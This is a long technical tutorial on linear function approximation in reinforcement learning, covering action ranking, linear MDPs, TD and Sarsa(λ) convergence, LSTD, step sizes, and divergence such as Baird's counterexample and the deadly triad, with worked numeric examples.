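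Suppose recharging is always worth 1 to the robot, and searching at charge c is worth 0.75 + c². The true gap between searching and recharging is c² − 0.25, so the robot should search at any charge above 0.5. The features 1 and c cannot represent c², but they can represent a gap of c − 0.5, which has the same sign as the true gap at every charge. The greedy policy is therefore optimal even though the values are wrong.

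*Global Optimization for Value Function Approximation* (2010) makes the reason for caring about this explicit. The goal is a policy that loses little reward compared with the optimal one, and good values are a means to that end. To check the ranking alone, the designer looks for weights that satisfy

w · [ x(s,a) − x(s,b) ] ≥ 1

for every state s, where a is the single best action and b is any other. A linear programming solver can find such weights or prove that none exist. The 1 could be any positive number, because doubling the weights doubles every gap. In the lamp problem with features (1, x₁, x₂), adding the four inequalities gives 0 ≥ 4, so there is no solution. Even if suitable weights exist, a learner that fits values may not find them.

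Expressing the values of every policy is a stronger requirement than expressing the optimal values. Sutton and Barto's exercise offers a choice between a left loop and a right loop. If the discount is 0.9 and the only feature is the optimal action value, a weight of 1 gives the optimal values exactly. Any other weight scales the left and right values by the same factor, so the feature cannot express the values of a policy for which their ratio is different.

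| Policy at the top state | Value of left | Value of right | Right ÷ left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right (optimal) | 8.67 | 9.47 | 1.092 |
| Right with probability 0.95 | 8.50 | 9.30 | 1.094 |
| Always left | 5.26 | 6.06 | 1.152 |

Only the optimal policy's values are in the span, but many algorithms also estimate the values of other policies during learning. Lagoudakis and Parr's method, for example, evaluates one policy after another. With ε fixed at 0.1, Sarsa's target would be the values in the middle row, which are slightly outside the span.

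### What the features have to predict

The rank test gives a yes-or-no answer but doesn't show what is wrong with the features. *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection* (Parr, Li and colleagues, 2008) offers a more detailed diagnosis for a fixed policy. It compares two ways of computing values from the same features. The first finds the projected fixed point, the weight vector at which the average bootstrapped update is zero. The second fits a linear model that predicts the next reward and the next feature vector from the current feature vector, then calculates the exact values in that model.

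With a single feature x, the model predicts a reward of ρx and a next feature value of px. The predicted return is ρx + γρpx + γ²ρp²x + …, which is a multiple of x with the weight

w = ρ / (1 − γp)

In the two-state example, the feature is 1 in A and 2 in B, and each state leads to the other. With the states weighted equally, the least-squares fits are ρ = (1 × 1 + 2 × 0)/5 = 0.2 and p = (1 × 2 + 2 × 1)/5 = 0.8. The feature's weight is therefore 0.2/(1 − 0.4) = 1/3.

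The fixed point gives the same weight. The formula for w says that w = ρ + γpw. Substituting the least-squares formulas for ρ and p, and multiplying by the sum of x² over the states, gives

sum over states of x · [ r + γwx′ − wx ] = 0

where x′ is the feature in the next state. The left side is the total bootstrapped update, so the equation is exactly the condition for the fixed point. Parr and colleagues prove the same result for any number of features using matrices, whenever the solution exists. A learner that never builds a model therefore ends up with the values that the best linear model on its features would have given it. If that model is poor, the values will reflect its errors.

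The equivalence leads to a formula for the Bellman error, the amount by which the one-step target exceeds the estimate in each state:

Bellman error = reward error + γ × (feature-prediction error) · w

The reward error is the actual expected reward minus the model's prediction. The feature-prediction error is the actual expected next feature vector minus the model's prediction. The table gives both contributions in the two-state example for three possible features. Each cell lists the number for A, then the number for B.

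| Feature | Reward error | Contribution of feature-prediction error | Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.8, −0.4 | 0.2, −0.1 | 1, −0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| 2, 1 | 0.2, −0.4 | −0.2, 0.4 | 0, 0 |

The constant feature predicts its own next value perfectly, so all the error comes from approximating the reward as 0.5 in both states. Parr and colleagues call a set of features subspace invariant when each feature's expected next value is exactly a weighted sum of the current features. Such features can represent the right values exactly if a weighted sum of them also equals the reward.

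In the last row, the feature is proportional to the true values. It predicts neither the reward nor its own next value correctly, but the errors cancel, so the value estimates are exact. Zero error in both predictions is enough for correct values, but this row shows that it isn't necessary.

Parr and colleagues used the formula to explain how existing methods of constructing features behaved on three problems, each with known transition probabilities and a fixed policy. On Lagoudakis and Parr's 50-state chain, the next values of proto-value functions could be predicted well from their current values, but the method still did poorly because a small number of these functions could not easily express the reward. Bellman-error features that started from the reward had no reward error, and all their remaining error came from predicting the features' next values.

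The contrast was sharper in a version of blackjack modified to suit the eigenvector-based methods. When proto-value functions were added in the usual order, from slowest-varying to fastest, they had almost no feature-prediction error but failed to match the reward until the last few were included. Choosing them by how well they matched the current Bellman error reduced that error more steadily. These results support checking the features against both the reward and the transitions. The experiments deliberately left out sampled data, so they do not show how well the methods work with it.

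The Bellman error also limits how wrong the values can be. The largest error in any value is at most the largest Bellman error divided by 1 − γ, a standard bound cited by Song, Parr and colleagues (2016) in *Linear Feature Encoding for Reinforcement Learning*. For the feature (1, 2), the bound is 1/0.5 = 2, and the actual largest error is 1, in state A. At a discount of 0.99, the same Bellman error would allow a value error of up to 100.

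### When the agent can choose

The 2008 analysis assumes a fixed policy. Song and colleagues extend it to action values and give an example where a feature predicts rewards and next states perfectly for each action but cannot represent the optimal value. The state is a number x, which is also the only feature. There are two actions, and neither changes x. The first earns x and the second earns −x. The best policy takes the first action when x is positive and the second when it is negative, so the optimal value is |x|/(1 − γ). This function has a kink at zero, which no multiple of x can reproduce.

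If each action has its own weight, weights of 1 and −1 rank the actions correctly for every x, so the features can represent an optimal policy. They can also represent the values of always taking the same action, but not the optimal action values.

A stronger condition avoids the problem. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (2021) distinguishes assuming that the optimal action values are linear in the features from assuming that the rewards and transition probabilities are. The second assumption defines a linear MDP, where MDP stands for Markov decision process:

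r(s,a) = θ · x(s,a)
P(s′|s,a) = μ(s′) · x(s,a)

Here θ is a vector of d numbers, and each possible next state s′ has its own vector μ(s′) of the same length. The learner does not need to be given either one.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, show that every policy's action values are then linear in the features. Their proof is for episodes of fixed length, but the same steps work with a discount. Let Vπ(s′) be the expected return from s′ under policy π. The Bellman equation is

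Qπ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · sum over s′ of P(s′|s,a) Vπ(s′)

Substituting the two linear formulas and taking out the common factor x(s,a) gives

Qπ(s,a) = x(s,a) · [ θ + γ · sum over s′ of μ(s′) Vπ(s′) ]

The bracketed term does not depend on s or a, so it is the required weight vector. Vπ can have any shape, including a kink, because it affects the result only through the sum over next states. Changing the policy changes Vπ and therefore the weights, but the action values stay in the span of the features.

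An MDP with tabular features is always a linear MDP. In the two-state example with one feature per state, θ = (1, 0), μ(A) = (0, 1) and μ(B) = (1, 0). The bracketed expression is then (1, 0) + 0.5 × [ (0, 1) × 4/3 + (1, 0) × 2/3 ] = (4/3, 2/3), which gives the correct weights.

A linear MDP can also have many more state–action pairs than features. Suppose a robot's choice affects only the probability p that its battery runs flat. If the battery runs flat, the reward is −3 and the next state comes from one fixed distribution. Otherwise, the reward is 1 and the next state comes from another fixed distribution. The two features 1 − p and p are then enough, however many states and actions there are. Two pairs with the same p have the same expected reward and the same chances of reaching each next state, so aliasing them does no harm.

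### How strong the linear MDP condition is

Predicting the average of the next features is easier than expressing the probability of every next state, because those probabilities must add up to 1. In Song and colleagues' example, the feature predicts the next state perfectly, but the feature vector at x = 2 is twice the one at x = 1. If the transition probabilities were linear in the features, they would add up to twice as much at x = 2 as at x = 1, so the example is not a linear MDP.

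*Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) compares the linear MDP condition with two weaker ones. One is that the features can express every policy's action values. The other is Bellman completeness, where one exact step of value backup, using the best next action, turns any function in the features' span into a function in that span. Every linear MDP satisfies both, but neither condition implies the other.

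The feature (2, 1) in the two-state example shows that features can express every policy's values without being Bellman complete. The example has only one policy, and its values are in the feature's span. But starting from estimates of 0, one exact backup gives 1 for A and 0 for B, which is not a multiple of (2, 1).

Zanette and colleagues describe an agent that starts in the middle of a long chain, with just enough time to walk straight to a reward at either end. The problem is Bellman complete at any chain length with only two features at each step, which mark whether the agent is still on course for the right or the left end. A linear MDP would need more features as the chain grew.

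The linear MDP assumption is strong, but researchers have reasons to make it. In *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) point out that linear action values for every policy would not be enough for their algorithms, which explore by backing up functions from outside the span of the features. Jin and colleagues also prove a partial converse for the case where there are finitely many states and each state has two actions with different feature vectors. If backing up any function in the span under any policy gives another function in the span, then the transition probabilities must be linear in the features.

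The proof compares two policies that differ only in one state, z. For a suitable function in the span of the features, the backups under the two policies differ by exactly P(z|s,a). Both backups are linear in the features, so P(z|s,a) is too. The same argument works for every state z.

### Testing the cart-pole features

The standard cart-pole simulation is deterministic, so each state and action lead to exactly one next state. In a linear MDP with d features, every distribution over next states is a weighted sum of the same d functions. A distribution that puts all its probability on one state is not a weighted sum of distributions that put all theirs on other states, so a deterministic linear MDP can have at most d different next states. The cart and pole can reach infinitely many states, so no finite number of features, including 512, can make this simulation a linear MDP.

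The features may still be able to approximate the values of a good policy, and the designer can test this on a sample of states. For each state, the designer simulates both pushes, following each with a policy that balances well, and records the returns. If each step earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, stopping after 1,000 steps omits at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ × 100, or about 0.004, of the return. The designer then fits the weights to these returns by least squares.

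The sample has to contain many more than 256 states, because 256 features per action can usually fit any 256 values exactly. Errors on states left out of the fit are more informative than errors on the fitted states. If the exact values from even a few states fail the rank test, the features cannot represent the full table, but passing on a sample does not prove that the remaining values will fit.

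The fit will almost certainly have some error on a continuous problem like this one, and whether that error matters depends on its size relative to the action gap. If every estimate is within e of the right value, the ranking is certain to be correct only where the gap exceeds 2e. The additive robot had errors of 1 and chose wrongly at low battery, where the gap was also 1. In cart-pole, the next push can often correct a wrong one, so the gap may be small even when the values are close to 100. An average error of 1% could then be too large for the estimates to rank the two pushes reliably.

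## Fitting the weights and knowing what they converge to

When the right action values lie outside the span of the features, the weights a linear learner ends up with depend on the learning algorithm. The theory is most complete for a fixed policy, where each state–action pair leads to the next with fixed probabilities, so pairs behave like states. Below, x is the feature vector of the current pair and x′ is that of the next one.

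### Semi-gradient updates

The most direct method is to wait for the actual return G and reduce the squared error (G − w·x)². Gradient descent on this error gives the Monte Carlo update:

w ← w + α [ G − w·x ] x

With suitably shrinking step sizes, the weights converge to the best least-squares fit to the true values. Temporal-difference (TD) learning bootstraps instead, replacing G with a one-step target:

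w ← w + α [ r + γ w·x′ − w·x ] x

This target also depends on w, so the full gradient of the squared difference would end in x − γx′ instead of x. TD learning ignores the effect of w on the target, which makes it a semi-gradient method. Its targets are usually less noisy than full returns because they contain one random reward instead of a long sum of them. But TD learning does not follow the gradient of the squared error, so the usual convergence proofs for gradient descent do not apply.

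In the two-state example, the feature is 1 in A and 2 in B, the discount is 0.5, and the true values are 4/3 and 2/3. The table shows each update divided by α.

| | Monte Carlo | Temporal-difference |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving A | 4/3 − w | 1 + 0.5 × 2w − w = 1 |
| Leaving B | 2 × (2/3 − 2w) = 4/3 − 4w | 2 × (0 + 0.5w − 2w) = −3w |
| Sum | 8/3 − 5w | 1 − 3w |
| Weight at which the sum is zero | 8/15 | 1/3 |

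Leaving A always raises the TD weight by α, because a higher weight raises A's target as much as its estimate. Only the updates at B can lower the weight. The agent visits A and B equally often, so the updates balance where their sum is zero, at a weight of 1/3. A TD learner that started at the best weight, 8/15, would move away from it.

### The projected fixed point

The best fit is the projection of the true values onto the span, which here is a line. TD learning cannot compute this projection because it never observes the true values. On average, it moves the estimates towards the result of an exact one-step backup followed by a projection of the backed-up values. The backup usually takes the estimates off the line, and the projection takes them to the nearest point on it. Starting from a weight of 0, the backup gives 1 for A and 0 for B, and the nearest point on the line has a weight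 of 0.2. Repeating the two operations gives 0.28, then 0.312, and so on towards 1/3. At 1/3, the projected fixed point, the backup moves the estimates from (1/3, 2/3) to (4/3, 1/6), and the projection moves them straight back.

The best fit's value error, (0.8, −0.4), is perpendicular to the line, and so is the TD solution's Bellman error, (1, −0.5). Each has a dot product of 0 with the feature values (1, 2).

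With more features, the line becomes a higher-dimensional subspace. The projection weights each state's squared error by how often that state occurs, so anything that changes those frequencies, such as a person interrupting the agent, can move the fixed point.

### The convergence theorem and its need for on-policy data

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear TD learning converges to the projected fixed point with probability 1. For a finite number of states, the main conditions are:

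- The policy is fixed, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the updates follow the states in the order it visits them.
- No feature is a weighted sum of the others.
- The step sizes never increase, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite. A step size of 1/t at step t qualifies.

The theorem also assumes that the process does not cycle with a fixed period. The two-state example violates this assumption, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy say they made it only to simplify the presentation.

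The proof depends on the stationary distribution, which is the long-run frequency of each state under the policy. Let V be any function of the state, and let PV be its expected value one step later. Then, averaging over the stationary distribution,

average of (PV)² ≤ average of V(s′)² = average of V(s)²

The inequality holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and the equality holds because s′ has the same distribution as s. Looking one step ahead therefore cannot increase a function's mean square. A backup also multiplies by γ, so it shrinks the distance between any two value functions to at most γ times what it was. Projection cannot move them further apart if it uses the same frequencies. The two operations together therefore have a single fixed point, and the average TD update always points partly towards it.

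The proof needs on-policy sampling to establish the equality. In the two-state example, the average squared feature is 2.5 both before and after a step. If 90% of the updates were in A, the average would be 1.3 before a step and 3.7 after it. The guarantee would then no longer hold, and with some sampling distributions the weights grow without limit. Since the stationary distribution is usually unknown, the practical way to sample from it is to run the policy and update along the way.

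### How far the fixed point can be from the best fit

Let m be the root-mean-square error of the best fit and e that of the fixed point. The value error of the best fit is perpendicular to the span, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

e² = m² + g²

where g is the distance between the two solutions. Both solutions are projections of backups. The best fit comes from backing up the true values, which the backup leaves unchanged, and the fixed point comes from backing up itself. Since backing up and projecting shrinks distances by at least a factor of γ, g is at most γe. Substituting this into the equation gives

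e ≤ m / √(1 − γ²)

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy originally proved a looser bound, e ≤ m/(1 − γ), which follows from e ≤ m + g. They credit V. Papavassiliou with the sharper one.

In the two-state example, m is 0.632 and e is 0.707. The looser bound on e is 1.265 and the sharper one is 0.730, so the sharper bound is nearly exact here. At a discount of 0.99, the looser bound is 100 times m and the sharper one is about 7.1 times m. If the features can represent the true values exactly, m is 0, so both bounds are 0 and TD learning finds the true values.

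These bounds concern average errors in values, not the ranking of actions.

### Eligibility traces and Sarsa(λ)

A one-step update corrects only the estimate for the pair that the agent has just left, so news of a delayed reward may need many visits to reach earlier pairs. An eligibility trace speeds this up. It is a fading sum of recent feature vectors, z, and the learner uses it in place of x:

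δ = r + γ w·x′ − w·x
z ← γλz + x
w ← w + αδz

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how quickly the trace fades. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, a feature vector from ten steps ago keeps (0.99 × 0.9)¹⁰, or about 32%, of its original strength. When x′ describes the action the agent actually takes next, this algorithm is linear Sarsa(λ). The trace starts at zero in each episode, and the last update uses the reward alone as its target.

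At λ = 0 the trace is just x, which gives the one-step method. At λ = 1 the fixed point is the best least-squares fit. The theorem covers every λ from 0 to 1, with a sharper error bound of

m × (1 − λγ) / √( (1 − γ)(1 + γ − 2λγ) )

For the two-state example, this gives:

| λ | Final weight | Error | Sharper bound | Original bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 1.265 |
| 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.949 |
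| 0.9 | 0.517 | 0.633 | 0.635 | 0.696 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |

Most of the benefit of raising λ comes well before it reaches 1. Higher values also make each update noisier, because it depends on more random rewards. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy cite experiments in which values below 1 made learning much faster, though they could not fully explain how λ affects speed.

### Changing policies and incomplete states

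Sarsa normally learns while its policy changes, which the theorem does not cover. In *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008) proved that one-step Sarsa with finitely many states still converges in this case if every action keeps some minimum probability and the policy changes gradually enough as the weights change. An epsilon-greedy policy fails the second condition because its probabilities jump when a different action gets the highest estimate. A softmax policy, which gives actions with higher estimates smoothly higher probabilities, can satisfy both conditions if the agent also explores at random. As exploration shrinks to zero, the policy approaches the greedy one and the guarantee no longer applies. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so epsilon-greedy Sarsa may still converge.

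For Q-learning, Melo and colleagues needed a much stronger condition. If every action's feature vector has the same length in a given state, the condition requires a discount below 1/√2, or about 0.71. The cart-pole layout copies the same 256 features for each action, so the vectors have equal length and the result does not apply at a discount of 0.99.

The theorem also assumes that the state includes everything about the past that matters. Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, proved that linear TD learning can converge without this assumption, mainly if long-run averages converge and the influence of the past fades quickly enough. The weights then converge to the projected fixed point of an artificial Markov process, whose transition probabilities are the long-run frequencies with which each observed state follows another.

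Suppose an agent sees only whether a lamp is on. The agent earns 1 on each step with the lamp on, and the lamp then goes off with probability 0.5. Once off, it stays off for exactly two steps. In the artificial process that treats each observation as a state, an unlit lamp comes on with probability 0.5 at every step, because half of all unlit steps are the second of a pair. At a discount of 0.5, TD learning with one feature per observation gives values of 1.5 for a lit lamp and 0.5 for an unlit one. The true values are 16/11 (about 1.45) for a lit lamp and, on average, 6/11 (about 0.55) for an unlit one.

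The features fit the artificial process exactly, yet both estimates are wrong. Kara derives the same 1/(1 − γ) error bound, but it limits only how far the estimates are from the artificial process's values. Bounding their distance from the true values requires further assumptions about how quickly the past stops mattering. A feature indicating whether the lamp had just gone off would remove the problem here.

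### Solving for the weights directly

At the one-step fixed point, the average update is zero. Collecting the terms that contain w gives a set of linear equations:

Aw = b, where A = average of x(x − γx′)ᵀ and b = average of rx

With d features, A is a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢ(xⱼ − γx′ⱼ). Least-squares temporal-difference learning, or LSTD, estimates A and b from recorded transitions and solves for w. In the two-state example, A = (1 × 0 + 2 × 1.5)/2 = 1.5 and b = (1 × 1 + 0 × 2)/2 = 0.5, so w = 1/3. One trip from state A to state B and back is enough data for LSTD to find this w exactly. On the same trip, semi-gradient learning with a step size of 0.1 would have moved the weight from 0 to only 0.07. For any other λ, the trace z replaces the first x in the matrix A and the x in b.

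LSTD takes more computation than a semi-gradient update. The work in a semi-gradient update is proportional to d, while LSTD has to store and update a matrix with d² entries. The cart-pole learner has 512 weights, so its matrix would have 262,144 entries, which a modern computer can handle easily. LSTD needs no step size, but A has no inverse when features are redundant, as in the robot's additive layout. Programmers usually add a small multiple of the identity matrix to A, and they then have to choose the size of that multiple.

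LSTD is a good choice for evaluating a fixed policy when data is scarce and there are up to a few thousand features. It is less convenient when the policy keeps changing, because its averages weight old and new data equally. Lagoudakis and Parr's method avoids this problem by recalculating x′ in its stored transitions for each new policy. Sarsa(λ) adapts during learning and can handle far more features. It also suits studies of how behaviour changes during learning, since LSTD skips the intermediate weights. If the features fit poorly and episodes are short, Monte Carlo updates or a λ near 1 avoid most of the extra error from bootstrapping.

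### Step sizes and the speed of convergence

With a constant step size, the weights usually keep moving around the fixed point. In the two-state example, a step size of 0.1 eventually makes the weight alternate between 0.333 and 0.233. A step size of 0.01 makes it alternate between 0.333 and 0.323, but learning takes about ten times as long. A common compromise is to start with a larger step size and reduce it later, or to average the weights over many steps.

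The right step size α depends on the features. One update moves the estimate by α(x·x) times the error, so it overshoots the current target when α(x·x) is above 1. In the cart-pole's third-order Fourier basis, all 256 features equal 1 when the four scaled variables are 0, so x·x is 256. A step size of 0.01 shared by all the features would then move the estimate by 2.56 times the error.

The 1997 theorem guarantees convergence but gives no rate. Later researchers derived rates, and many of their proofs relied on projecting the weights back into a ball of fixed radius after each update, which differs from projecting values onto the span. Practitioners don't project the weights, and choosing the radius requires some knowledge of the solution.

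Lee and Orabona (2025), in *A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, removed the need for the projection step in a case that had been open since 2018. They showed that after T steps the expected error of the averaged weights, measured as a squared distance from the fixed point, shrinks roughly as 1/√T. This measure excludes the error caused by the features themselves. The step sizes shrink slightly faster than 1/√t, which makes the sum of their squares finite. Since the average update never points away from the fixed point, they could show that weights that have stayed within a certain range so far will remain there.

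This rate does not depend on the curvature, ω, which measures how strongly the average update pulls the weights towards the fixed point in the direction where the pull is weakest. Other analyses give a rate of about 1/(ωT), which can be useless when ω is tiny. Ignoring constants, it is better than the first rate once T exceeds 1/ω², which is a million steps for ω = 0.001.

*A Single Stepsize Suffices for Unprojected Linear TD(0)* (Lee and Orabona, 2026) gives one step-size schedule that achieves whichever rate is better without requiring knowledge of ω. The result holds with high probability for a single run, not just on average over runs. However, the schedule depends on the mixing time, which measures how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. The constants in the proof also require the first step size to be below 1/2,304 when the longest feature vector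 has length 1. These results are more useful as evidence that plain TD learning is sound than as advice on setting its step size.

### Telling slow learning from a poor fit

A large error can mean that the weights are still far from the fixed point, or that the fixed point is poor. To compare the two cases, we add a second learner to the two-state example and give it a constant feature as well as the original one. It can represent the true values exactly, but its two features are similar enough that its curvature is only about 0.1, compared with 1.5 for the original learner. The table shows the root-mean-square error when both learners start from zero and repeatedly apply the average update with a step size of 0.1.

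| Updates | Original feature | With constant feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.054 | 1.054 |
| 10 | 0.759 | 0.587 |
| 100 | 0.707 | 0.226 |
| 500 | 0.707 | 0.004 |

The original learner has converged by 100 updates, so further training won't improve it. The second learner still has a sizeable error at that point, but it only needs more training. Q-learning on Lagoudakis and Parr's pendulum also only needed more training.

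In larger problems, the true values are unknown, so the designer needs other signs of convergence. The size of individual TD errors is a poor guide. At the original learner's fixed point, they remain 1 in A and −0.5 in B however long training continues. The average of δx, computed with the weights held fixed, is zero there. But when the curvature is low, this average can be small while the weights are still far from the solution. After 100 updates, the second learner's average update has a length of only 0.08 before multiplying by the step size, but its weights are still 0.77 away from the solution.

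A more reliable check is to solve Aw = b on data from the same policy, using the same λ, and compare the estimates with the learner's. If they differ substantially and the data are plentiful, the learner needs more updates or a better step size. If they agree but both differ from the returns in fresh simulations, more training will not help. The designer can then fit the weights directly to the returns to see how much of the error comes from bootstrapping. In the two-state example, this reduces the error only from 0.707 to 0.632, so little of the error comes from bootstrapping and the learner needs better features.

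## Recognising and preventing divergence

Temporal-difference learning is not guaranteed to converge when it doesn't update each state in proportion to how often the policy visits it. The weights can then grow without limit, even when the features can represent the true values exactly.

### One weight that keeps growing

Take the two-state example with its single feature, 1 in A and 2 in B, but set every reward to 0 and the discount to 0.9. Both true values are then 0, and a weight of 0 gives them exactly. Now suppose the learner makes updates only on leaving A. The estimate for A is w and the target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, so the error is 0.8w. For any discount, the update is

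w ← [ 1 + α(2γ − 1) ] w

With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the weight by 1.08. The weight doubles about every nine updates, and after 100 updates it is about 2,200 times its starting value. Raising the estimate for A raises the target by more, so the gap between them keeps growing. Reducing the step size to 0.01 only slows this growth by a factor of about ten. With a discount of 0.5 or less, the weight does not grow.

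Also updating the weight when the agent leaves B would prevent this divergence. The error there is 0.9w − 2w = −1.1w and the feature is 2, so each update multiplies the weight by 0.78. One trip through both states multiplies it by 1.08 × 0.78, or about 0.84. If the learner instead picks at random which state to update, the average update moves the weight away from zero when more than about 73% of the updates are at A.

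We can see what happens near that threshold by restoring the reward of 1 on leaving A, which makes the true values at this discount 5.26 for A and 4.74 for B.

| Share of updates in A | Fixed point (weight) | Estimates for A and B | Nearby weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71, 1.43 | move towards it |
| 70% | 7 | 7, 14 | move towards it |
| 80% | −4 | −4, −8 | move away from it |

The value estimates can become impossible before the weights diverge. At 70% the learner still converges, but its estimate for B is 14, when rewards of at most 1 can add up to no more than 10 at this discount.

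### Baird's counterexample

In 1995, Leemon Baird published a fully specified problem that produces this kind of failure. Its usual form has seven states and two actions, with every reward 0 and a discount of 0.99. One action always leads to state 7, and the other leads to one of states 1 to 6 at random. The learner evaluates the policy that always moves to state 7, but the agent collecting the data takes that action only one time in seven, so it visits all seven states equally often. To correct for the difference, the learner skips the transitions in which the agent took the other action and multiplies the remaining updates by seven.

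The learner has eight weights, and its estimates are

states 1 to 6: 2wᵢ + w₈
state 7: w₇ + 2w₈

The feature for the shared weight w₈ is 1 in six states and 2 in state 7, which follows them, as in the one-weight example. If w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, the estimates are 3 for each of the first six states and 12 for state 7. The target for the first six is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, which is 8.88 above their estimates. With a step size of 0.01, the average update raises those estimates by 0.127 and their target by 0.150. The gap widens to about 8.90, and the weights eventually grow without limit.

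The seven feature vectors are linearly independent, so the features can represent any table of values, including the correct one. The weights diverge even when the learner computes the exact expected update in every state, so neither limited features nor noise causes the divergence. The weights converge when the only change is to update each state as often as the policy under evaluation visits it.

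### The deadly triad

Both examples combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad, because removing any one of the three prevents this kind of divergence. The one-weight example shows why:

- Without function approximation, A and B have separate weights. Updates in A leave the estimate for B alone, so the estimate for A settles at 0.9 times that value.
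- Without bootstrapping, the target is the actual return, which is 0. Each update then multiplies the weight by 0.9.
- Without off-policy data, an update in B follows every update in A, and the weight shrinks on each round trip.

The combination makes divergence possible but not certain. With half the updates in each state, even randomly ordered updates converge.

A learner that gives up function approximation must go back to tables, and one that gives up bootstrapping must wait for complete returns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives three reasons for off-policy learning: the learner can reuse old data, explore while learning about a greedy policy, and estimate a policy's performance without running it.

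### When linear Q-learning stays bounded

A Q-learning agent usually takes mostly greedy actions, so its data are close to what the policy in its target would produce. In Baird's example of divergence, by contrast, the data come from a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the estimates. Many researchers nevertheless came to believe that linear Q-learning was prone to diverge, because Q-learning is off-policy.

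Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, proved that this can be enough to keep the weights bounded, a question that had been open for more than three decades. The proof leaves the Q-learning update unchanged and restricts only how the agent explores. With probability ε, the agent draws an action from a fixed distribution. Otherwise it uses a softmax policy:

probability of a is proportional to exp( κ w·x(s,a) ), with κ = κ₀/‖w‖ when ‖w‖ is at least 1

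Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Dividing by it keeps the policy the same when a long weight vector is multiplied by ten. An ordinary softmax would become greedier as the weights grew, so a small relative change in the weights could abruptly switch the agent's actions.

The theorem has several other conditions. There are finitely many states and actions, and purely random exploration leads to a single long-run distribution over them. No feature is redundant on the data from that exploration. The step sizes shrink in the usual way, κ₀ is large enough to make the softmax nearly greedy, and the exploration probability satisfies

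ε < (1 − γ)² / [ (1 − γ)² + γ² ]

This limit is 50% at a discount factor of 0.5, about 1.2% at 0.9 and about 0.01% at 0.99. The common choice of ε = 0.1 is within the limit only when the discount factor is below 0.75.

The limit is needed because the rewards hardly affect the updates when the weights are very large. Nearly on-policy data then pull the weights inwards, much as in the convergence proof for a fixed policy, but randomly chosen actions can push them outwards. In Meyn's calculations for Baird's example, the average update was stable with little exploration and unstable with more, but with almost no exploration it pulled the weights only very weakly towards the solution.

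Under these conditions, the weights eventually stay within a bound that does not depend on their initial values, and at least one projected fixed point exists. For epsilon-greedy exploration, Meyn proved only that a fixed point exists, and that point may require choosing randomly between tied actions.

Liu and colleagues added a rate at which the weights converge to the bounded region. They assume that a uniformly random policy can reach any state from any other and does not cycle at a fixed period. The step size at step t is α/(t + t₀)^p, with 0.5 < p ≤ 1 and a large enough t₀. The expected squared length of the weight vector is then at most a constant plus a multiple of its initial value that shrinks over time. Earlier analyses usually needed changes to the algorithm or stronger assumptions about the data or features.

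A fixed exploration policy offers no such protection. In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) studied a learner with one weight that chose between two actions with equal probability. Depending on the problem's parameters, there was one stable fixed point, two (with the weight diverging from some starting points), or none. With the softmax policy above, the average update at large weights pointed inwards in all three cases.

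### Bounded weights can still give bad values

The constant in Liu and colleagues' bound does not shrink with more training, and their result gives no guarantee about the quality of the values inside the bounded region. With two or more features, the weights might cycle within that region forever.

Mehta and Meyn found a problem where Q-learning can settle on a bad policy even though the features can represent the optimal values. The problem has two states, two actions and a discount of 0.75, and the agent minimises costs. The first feature is the optimal action value itself, so weights of (1, 0) are exactly right. The second is the optimal action value for a different set of costs. With an exploration probability of 0.001, there is a second stable solution near (0, 1). In 500 runs of Q-learning from a starting point between the two solutions, about half settled on each.

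The optimal policy always takes action 1, but the policy at the second solution takes action 0 in state 0. Starting from state 0, the expected discounted cost is 2.92 under the optimal policy and 6.56 under the second solution's policy. The mistake persists because the agent's cost estimates are correct for every action that the bad policy takes, so its usual experience gives it no reason to revise them. The agent estimates that taking action 1 in state 0 would cost 8.57. Taking it once and then returning to the bad policy would cost only about 5.10, but the agent almost never tries it.

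Choosing every action at random removed the bad solution in this problem. More exploration can therefore help a learner find better values, but in other problems it can make the weights diverge.

Poor features can produce a similar result without any instability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes an economic growth model with 100 states and 50 actions, where the agent decides how much capital to keep. A linear method that repeatedly refitted its action values converged after 339 rounds, but its policy matched the optimal one in only 4% of states. With a feature that fit the structure of the problem, the same method matched it in 98% of states, as did an exact solution on the same grid.

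### What the remedies cost

The table shows several remedies applied to the one-weight example, with zero rewards, updates only in A, a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1.

| Remedy | Effect on the weight | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 1.08 per update | — |
| Target network, refreshed every 100 updates | × 1.8 per refresh | Delayed targets |
| Limiting next-state values to between −10 and 10 | settles at 9 or −9 | Possibly wrong values |
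| Gradient temporal-difference learning | × 0.936 per update | A second weight vector and step size |
| Penalty of 0.9 on the weight | × 0.99 per update | Bias towards zero |
| Averaging, with a feature of 1 in both states | × 0.99 per update | Restricted features |

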